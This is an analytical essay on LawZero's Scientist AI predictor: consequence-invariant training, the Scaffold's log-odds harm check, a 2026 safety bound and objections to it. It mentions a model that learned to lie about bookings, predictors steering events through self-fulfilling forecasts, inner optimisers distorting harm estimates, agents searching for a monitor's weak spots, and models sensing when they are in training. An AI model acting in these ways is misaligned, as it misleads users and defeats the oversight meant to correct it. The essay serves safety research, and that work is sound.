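LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the World Cup correctly. He could predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly. Consequence-invariant training aims never to reward a predictor for making its own predictions come true in this way. In plain terms, the training objective, the rule for updating the network, and the rule for choosing among its saved versions (checkpoints) must not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. This applies whether those consequences are actual, predicted or merely desired.

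This forbids reinforcement learning on the effects of answers, the method that taught the travel-booking model to lie about its bookings. It also forbids the subtler practice of releasing several checkpoints and keeping the one whose forecasts come true most often.

The rule still allows a predictor to learn about consequences, including those of its own answers. During training, Fornasiere and colleagues would ask it how likely an event would be if it gave the answer q, even though it might actually give a different one. They treat q as an intervention, so it can change the predictor's beliefs about the future but not about the past. Training grades the resulting forecast but passes back no signal that favours one q over another. Developers could supply examples by building toy situations in which a forecast affects the outcome and adding the results to the records. Fornasiere and colleagues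 say that accurately evaluating such questions is an open problem.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. Let σ be any reshuffling of the possible worlds that swaps some futures for others but leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Let σQ be the predictor that answers every question as Q would answer the reshuffled question. Write J(Q) for the training loss and ν(Q′ | Q) for the probability that the next training step turns Q into Q′. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

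J(σQ) = J(Q) and ν(σQ′ | σQ) = ν(Q′ | Q).

If two futures are equally likely under the prior, swapping them would not change how training goes. The paper proves that the posterior has the corresponding symmetry.

One of its examples shows what this symmetry excludes. A marker moves left or right along a line, one step at a time, and the predictor announces the probability that the next step will be to the right. Announcing any probability between 25% and 75% makes it the true probability. A predictor could therefore draw the marker to position 10, with accurate forecasts throughout, by announcing 75% whenever the marker is to the left of 10 and 25% whenever it is to the right. Swapping left and right turns a 75% forecast at position −5 into a 25% forecast at position 5, so a symmetric predictor that makes the first forecast must also make the second, but this one announces 75% at both positions.

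However, a predictor that pulls the marker to 0 still passes, because 0 is its own mirror image. The symmetry can also fail to constrain the choices that matter most. For example, a permitted reshuffling can swap a calm town with a bank run only if the prior gives equal weight to both and to everything that follows from them. The plain rule therefore seems to matter more. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would find it hard to check the mathematical condition by observing a predictor's answers, and that the exact relation between the plain and mathematical versions is still an open question.

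### Deciding what to release

The predictor never decides which answers people see. The audited code that surrounds it, called the Scaffold, does that by following written criteria.

If a hospital asks whether the pump is safe today, releasing the answer cannot change whether the pump is safe, so the Scaffold can start from 24%. If the hospital asks whether the company will recall the pump this year, the company may react to the forecast. Suppose the chance of a recall is 30% plus half of the forecast the Scaffold releases. The Scaffold then searches for a forecast that would still match the predictor's estimate after its release. Here that forecast is 60%, since 30% plus half of 60% is 60%.

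Next comes the harm check. People choose a harmful event H in advance. The predictor estimates its probability twice: h₁ if the Scaffold releases the answer and h₀ if it stays silent. The Scaffold withholds the answer if

ln(h₁ / (1 − h₁)) − ln(h₀ / (1 − h₀)) ≥ α,

where α is a threshold set by the designers. The left side is the rise in the log-odds of harm. Let H be the event that patients come to harm because they suddenly stop using their pumps, with a probability of 3% after the 60% forecast and 1% without it. The log-odds rise by 1.12, and if α is 0.5, the Scaffold withholds the forecast.

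In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction.

Measuring harm in log-odds makes the check very sensitive to rare events and less sensitive to common ones. With α at 0.5, the Scaffold would withhold an answer that raised a risk from one in a million to three in a million, but release one that raised a risk from 50% to 60%. The outcome also depends heavily on what H includes. In the pump example, withholding the forecast leaves patients using a device that is probably unsafe. If H also covered injuries from faulty pumps, withholding the forecast might be more harmful than releasing it, and the Scaffold would release it. The paper assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious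 option and leaves other cases for separate analysis.

Bengio and colleagues' 2024 guardrail used the highest estimate of harm among the plausible theories. This guardrail uses the predictor's overall probability of harm, which averages across theories and can hide a high estimate from one of them. Heitzig suggests that the predictor also give a range for the harm, so that the Scaffold could act on the upper end and refer unclear cases to people.

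### The 2026 bound

Even if the posterior is safe, training only approximates it and could end with an unsafe predictor. The paper calls a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the harm check would raise the log-odds of H over the whole period of use by more than a chosen limit, compared with giving no answers.

The proof sorts all possible predictors into bands with nearly the same training loss, which means that those in one band disagree with the posterior by about the same amount overall. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's weights are still random. Let C be the most by which training can multiply that share within any band. Then, at every step of training,

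chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

In this invented example, C is 1,000:

| Band | Dangerous share at the start | Highest share after training | Chance that training ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| High loss | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| Medium loss | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 9% |
| Low loss | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 100 million | 90% |

R is one in a billion, from the middle row, so the bound is one in a million. The chance of a dangerous result is the average of the third column, weighted by the fourth, which is at most one in ten million. The theorem holds because an average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged.

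The theorem is correct, but it doesn't establish that either number is small. It requires only that some finite C exists, which is always true if the number of bands is finite and training cannot reach predictors that were impossible at the start. In the table, a C of 100 billion would cover every possible result of training, because it is enough to raise even the smallest share to 100%. The bound would then be 100, which is uninformative because a probability can never exceed 1.

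Bengio and colleagues reserve words such as "theorem" for what they prove, namely the bound and the symmetry of the posterior. They argue, but do not prove, that R is small and that training does not increase the dangerous share by much. They acknowledge that neither number can be calculated directly in practice.

The bound also stays the same throughout training, so it doesn't support the claim in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that accuracy and safety reinforce each other. A simpler result in the paper's appendix comes closer to supporting it. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior, and the deployed system becomes as safe as one that uses the posterior itself. But that helps only if a system using the posterior with the harm check is safe. This is a further assumption, and it may fail because small risks can add up. If each of 1,000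 answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects were cumulative, the log-odds would rise by 10, turning a one-in-a-million risk into one of about 2%.

### Whether dangerous predictors are rare

The case for a small R is that serious harm usually requires many errors that fit together. In the paper's example, the predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to many users who were healthy at first. Suppose this harm occurs only if the predictor approves 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a band would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

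Bengio and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also offer a geometric version, which treats a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question. In an invented example, the space has 100,000 dimensions, and 100 of them matter for a particular harm. If the arrow were equally likely to point in any direction, those 100 would account for about 0.1% of its squared length on average. The chance of their accounting for 1% or more would be below 10⁻¹⁴⁰.

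A neural network uses the same weights to produce all its answers, so its errors are correlated and more likely in some directions than in others. One flaw can cause thousands of matching errors. If one predictor in 1,000 consistently underestimated the danger of emotional dependence, the share of predictors that approved all 10,000 replies could be close to one in 1,000. The paper acknowledges that its estimate can break down if harmful errors lie along directions in which low-loss predictors commonly vary.

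One such flaw looks especially easy to acquire. A predictor might learn a lot about chemistry before it learns that its own answers have effects. It would then estimate the same chance of harm whether the Scaffold released an answer or not. The difference would be zero, so every answer would pass the check, including the one about the toxin. Ignorance about one kind of question is enough to cause this, without any plan or coordination. Bengio and colleagues require that questions about harm carry a minimum weight in training, so the ignorance would raise the loss, but only in proportion to that weight. The predictor's loss might still fall in the same band as that of many harmless predictors.

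Measuring R would also be difficult. R describes randomly initialised networks that happen to have a given loss. Almost no randomly initialised networks would have a low loss, so a developer could not find enough examples by generating networks at random. The paper suggests borrowing methods from statistical physics that estimate how common rare states are, and searching narrow bands for dangerous predictors. Such a search would refute the claim that R is small if it found many, but it would not confirm the claim even if it found none.

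### Objections and the replies to them

Bengio and colleagues argue that even if training produced an inner optimiser, it would have to distort many answers about harm in a consistent way, and that such patterns are rare whatever causes them. The optimiser would get no reward for influencing future data, since each training run uses a fixed set of records. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which should make long plans harder to carry out, though the Scaffold may include a history of earlier questions in the context.

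This reply depends on C, because rarity at the start matters little if training favours whatever the dangerous predictors have in common. Suppose one low-loss predictor in a trillion contains a general planner, and one planner in a hundred has a dangerous goal. The dangerous share at the start is then one in 100 trillion. If planning is so useful that half of all training runs produce a planner, the share rises to one in 200, so C, the factor by which training raises it, is 500 billion. Dangerous goals become more common in this example because training favours planning, even though nobody rewards the goals themselves. Bengio and colleagues accept that selecting for capability could increase danger in this way but expect the effect to be modest. They propose testing whether anything the optimiser responds to, such as gradient size, predicts danger among predictors with the same loss.

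Another objection is that a network may contain knowledge that its outputs don't reveal, a problem researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer must write its reasoning in ordinary sentences, which people can inspect, and the predictor must give each sentence a probability. If the reasoning doesn't support the conclusion, the probabilities will be inconsistent, and training penalises that. But Bengio and colleagues concede that a network could contain beliefs that never appear in its written reasoning, or that an inner optimiser could produce coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter. They rely on the bound to cover these cases.

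Bengio and colleagues argue that even when an answer can change the outcome it predicts, the predictor never has to choose among self-fulfilling answers. It only reports what would happen after each possible answer, and each of those questions has one correct posterior. The Scaffold chooses which answer to release. It prefers the least harmful answer, and Fornasiere and colleagues suggest it could also choose the one that commits least about the future, which is close to Heitzig's rule. This division of labour is good, but it still depends on estimates of what would happen after answers that nobody releases.

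Finally, an honest predictor may be wrong. To address this, the paper proposes wide safety margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is large. Its safety argument excludes isolated honest mistakes and defines danger according to the posterior. If the records contain no sign that a certain chemical is toxic, an answer about it may be safe according to the posterior, and a predictor that matches the posterior won't count as dangerous even if the answer harms many people.

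The same definition matters for malign hypotheses. A prior that favours short causal explanations resembles the universal prior, so the posterior might give weight to some malign hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues reply that if a hidden malicious agent dominated the posterior, the Explainer would reveal it, and its expected harms would make the Scaffold withhold more answers. That works if the hypothesis accurately represents the agent and the harm it would cause. A malign hypothesis of the kind Christiano described would also distort the harm estimates, making the fatal answer look safe. Training the network to match the posterior more closely would then make the problem worse.

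### Later training runs

The records stay fixed only within one run. Bengio and colleagues allow a later run to include the observed effects of earlier answers as ordinary records. Suppose the first predictor announces a 60% chance of a recall at each of 100 similar companies, and 60 of them recall their pumps, when only 30 would have without the announcement. If the new records include the announcements, the next predictor can learn that they caused some of the recalls. Otherwise, it will learn that 60% of such companies recall their pumps.

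Either way, the new training run gives no predictor credit for having caused a recall. The loop resembles the newspaper publisher's retraining, which could settle on bank runs without rewarding them. The mathematical condition doesn't limit this drift, because it treats everything in the records as past, whoever caused it. Good labels on the predictor's own earlier answers would help, and so would records from cases where nobody saw an answer.

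Choosing among designs could be a more serious way to restore the feedback from outcomes to the predictor. If a company released two versions of the predictor and kept the more accurate one, that choice could reward steering, just as population-based training did. The paper's introduction rules out using deployment results to select future predictors, but the formal requirement covers only the training process, not the people who decide which process to run next.

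Developers would find the broader rule hard to follow. They would rightly replace a predictor whose answers caused a disaster, but that also selects designs by their consequences, and it removes only the designs whose harm people noticed. A workable compromise might be to compare designs on fixed records and on forecasts that nobody reads until the outcome is known. Developers could then investigate any harm separately, without using overall success after release to choose a design.

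### What the safety argument leaves out

The argument covers hidden goals in a single predictor, but not deliberate misuse, questions written to trick the system, or interactions between several predictors. It also assumes that nobody has chosen the prior or the records to make the posterior steer events.

The exclusion of agents built on the predictor matters most for LawZero's plans. Lu and Bengio describe an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt a service or create a new weakness, and the Scaffold decides whether to go ahead. LawZero's Iulian Serban calls the system "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems".

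When a predictor checks an agent's proposed actions, its errors no longer have to line up by chance to cause harm, because the agent can search for them. Suppose the predictor wrongly approves one dangerous action in 1,000, at random. An agent that proposes 1,000 different versions of a dangerous action has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. Even if the predictor has no goals, the agent would supply the coordination that the safety argument treats as very unlikely. The same worry applies inside Scientist AI, where a neutral estimator checks the ideas and arguments that another component generates. Fornasiere and colleagues think this check means the generator need not be trustworthy, but a generator that learns which arguments get approved may also learn where the estimator is weak.

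*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post written before the 2026 paper, predicts that the system would run into the same alignment failures as agents. It also questions how an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 design largely answers the second objection, since its predictor models the effects of its own answers. The first objection still applies whenever someone connects the predictor to an agent.

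Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no trained version of the predictor, but it did list an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. While a model processed one sentence, researchers either switched off some of its internal activations, as dropout does in training, or added random noise to them. They then asked the model which sentence they had done this to. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. The researchers raise the possibility that a model could use such signs to detect when it is in training.

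That is another reason to be cautious about starting from an existing language model, which may already have learned human goals from its training text. Bengio and colleagues specify that the predictor should start from random weights. They think retraining an existing model on contextualised records could still give useful evidence about the method, though the result would not be the system their safety argument describes.
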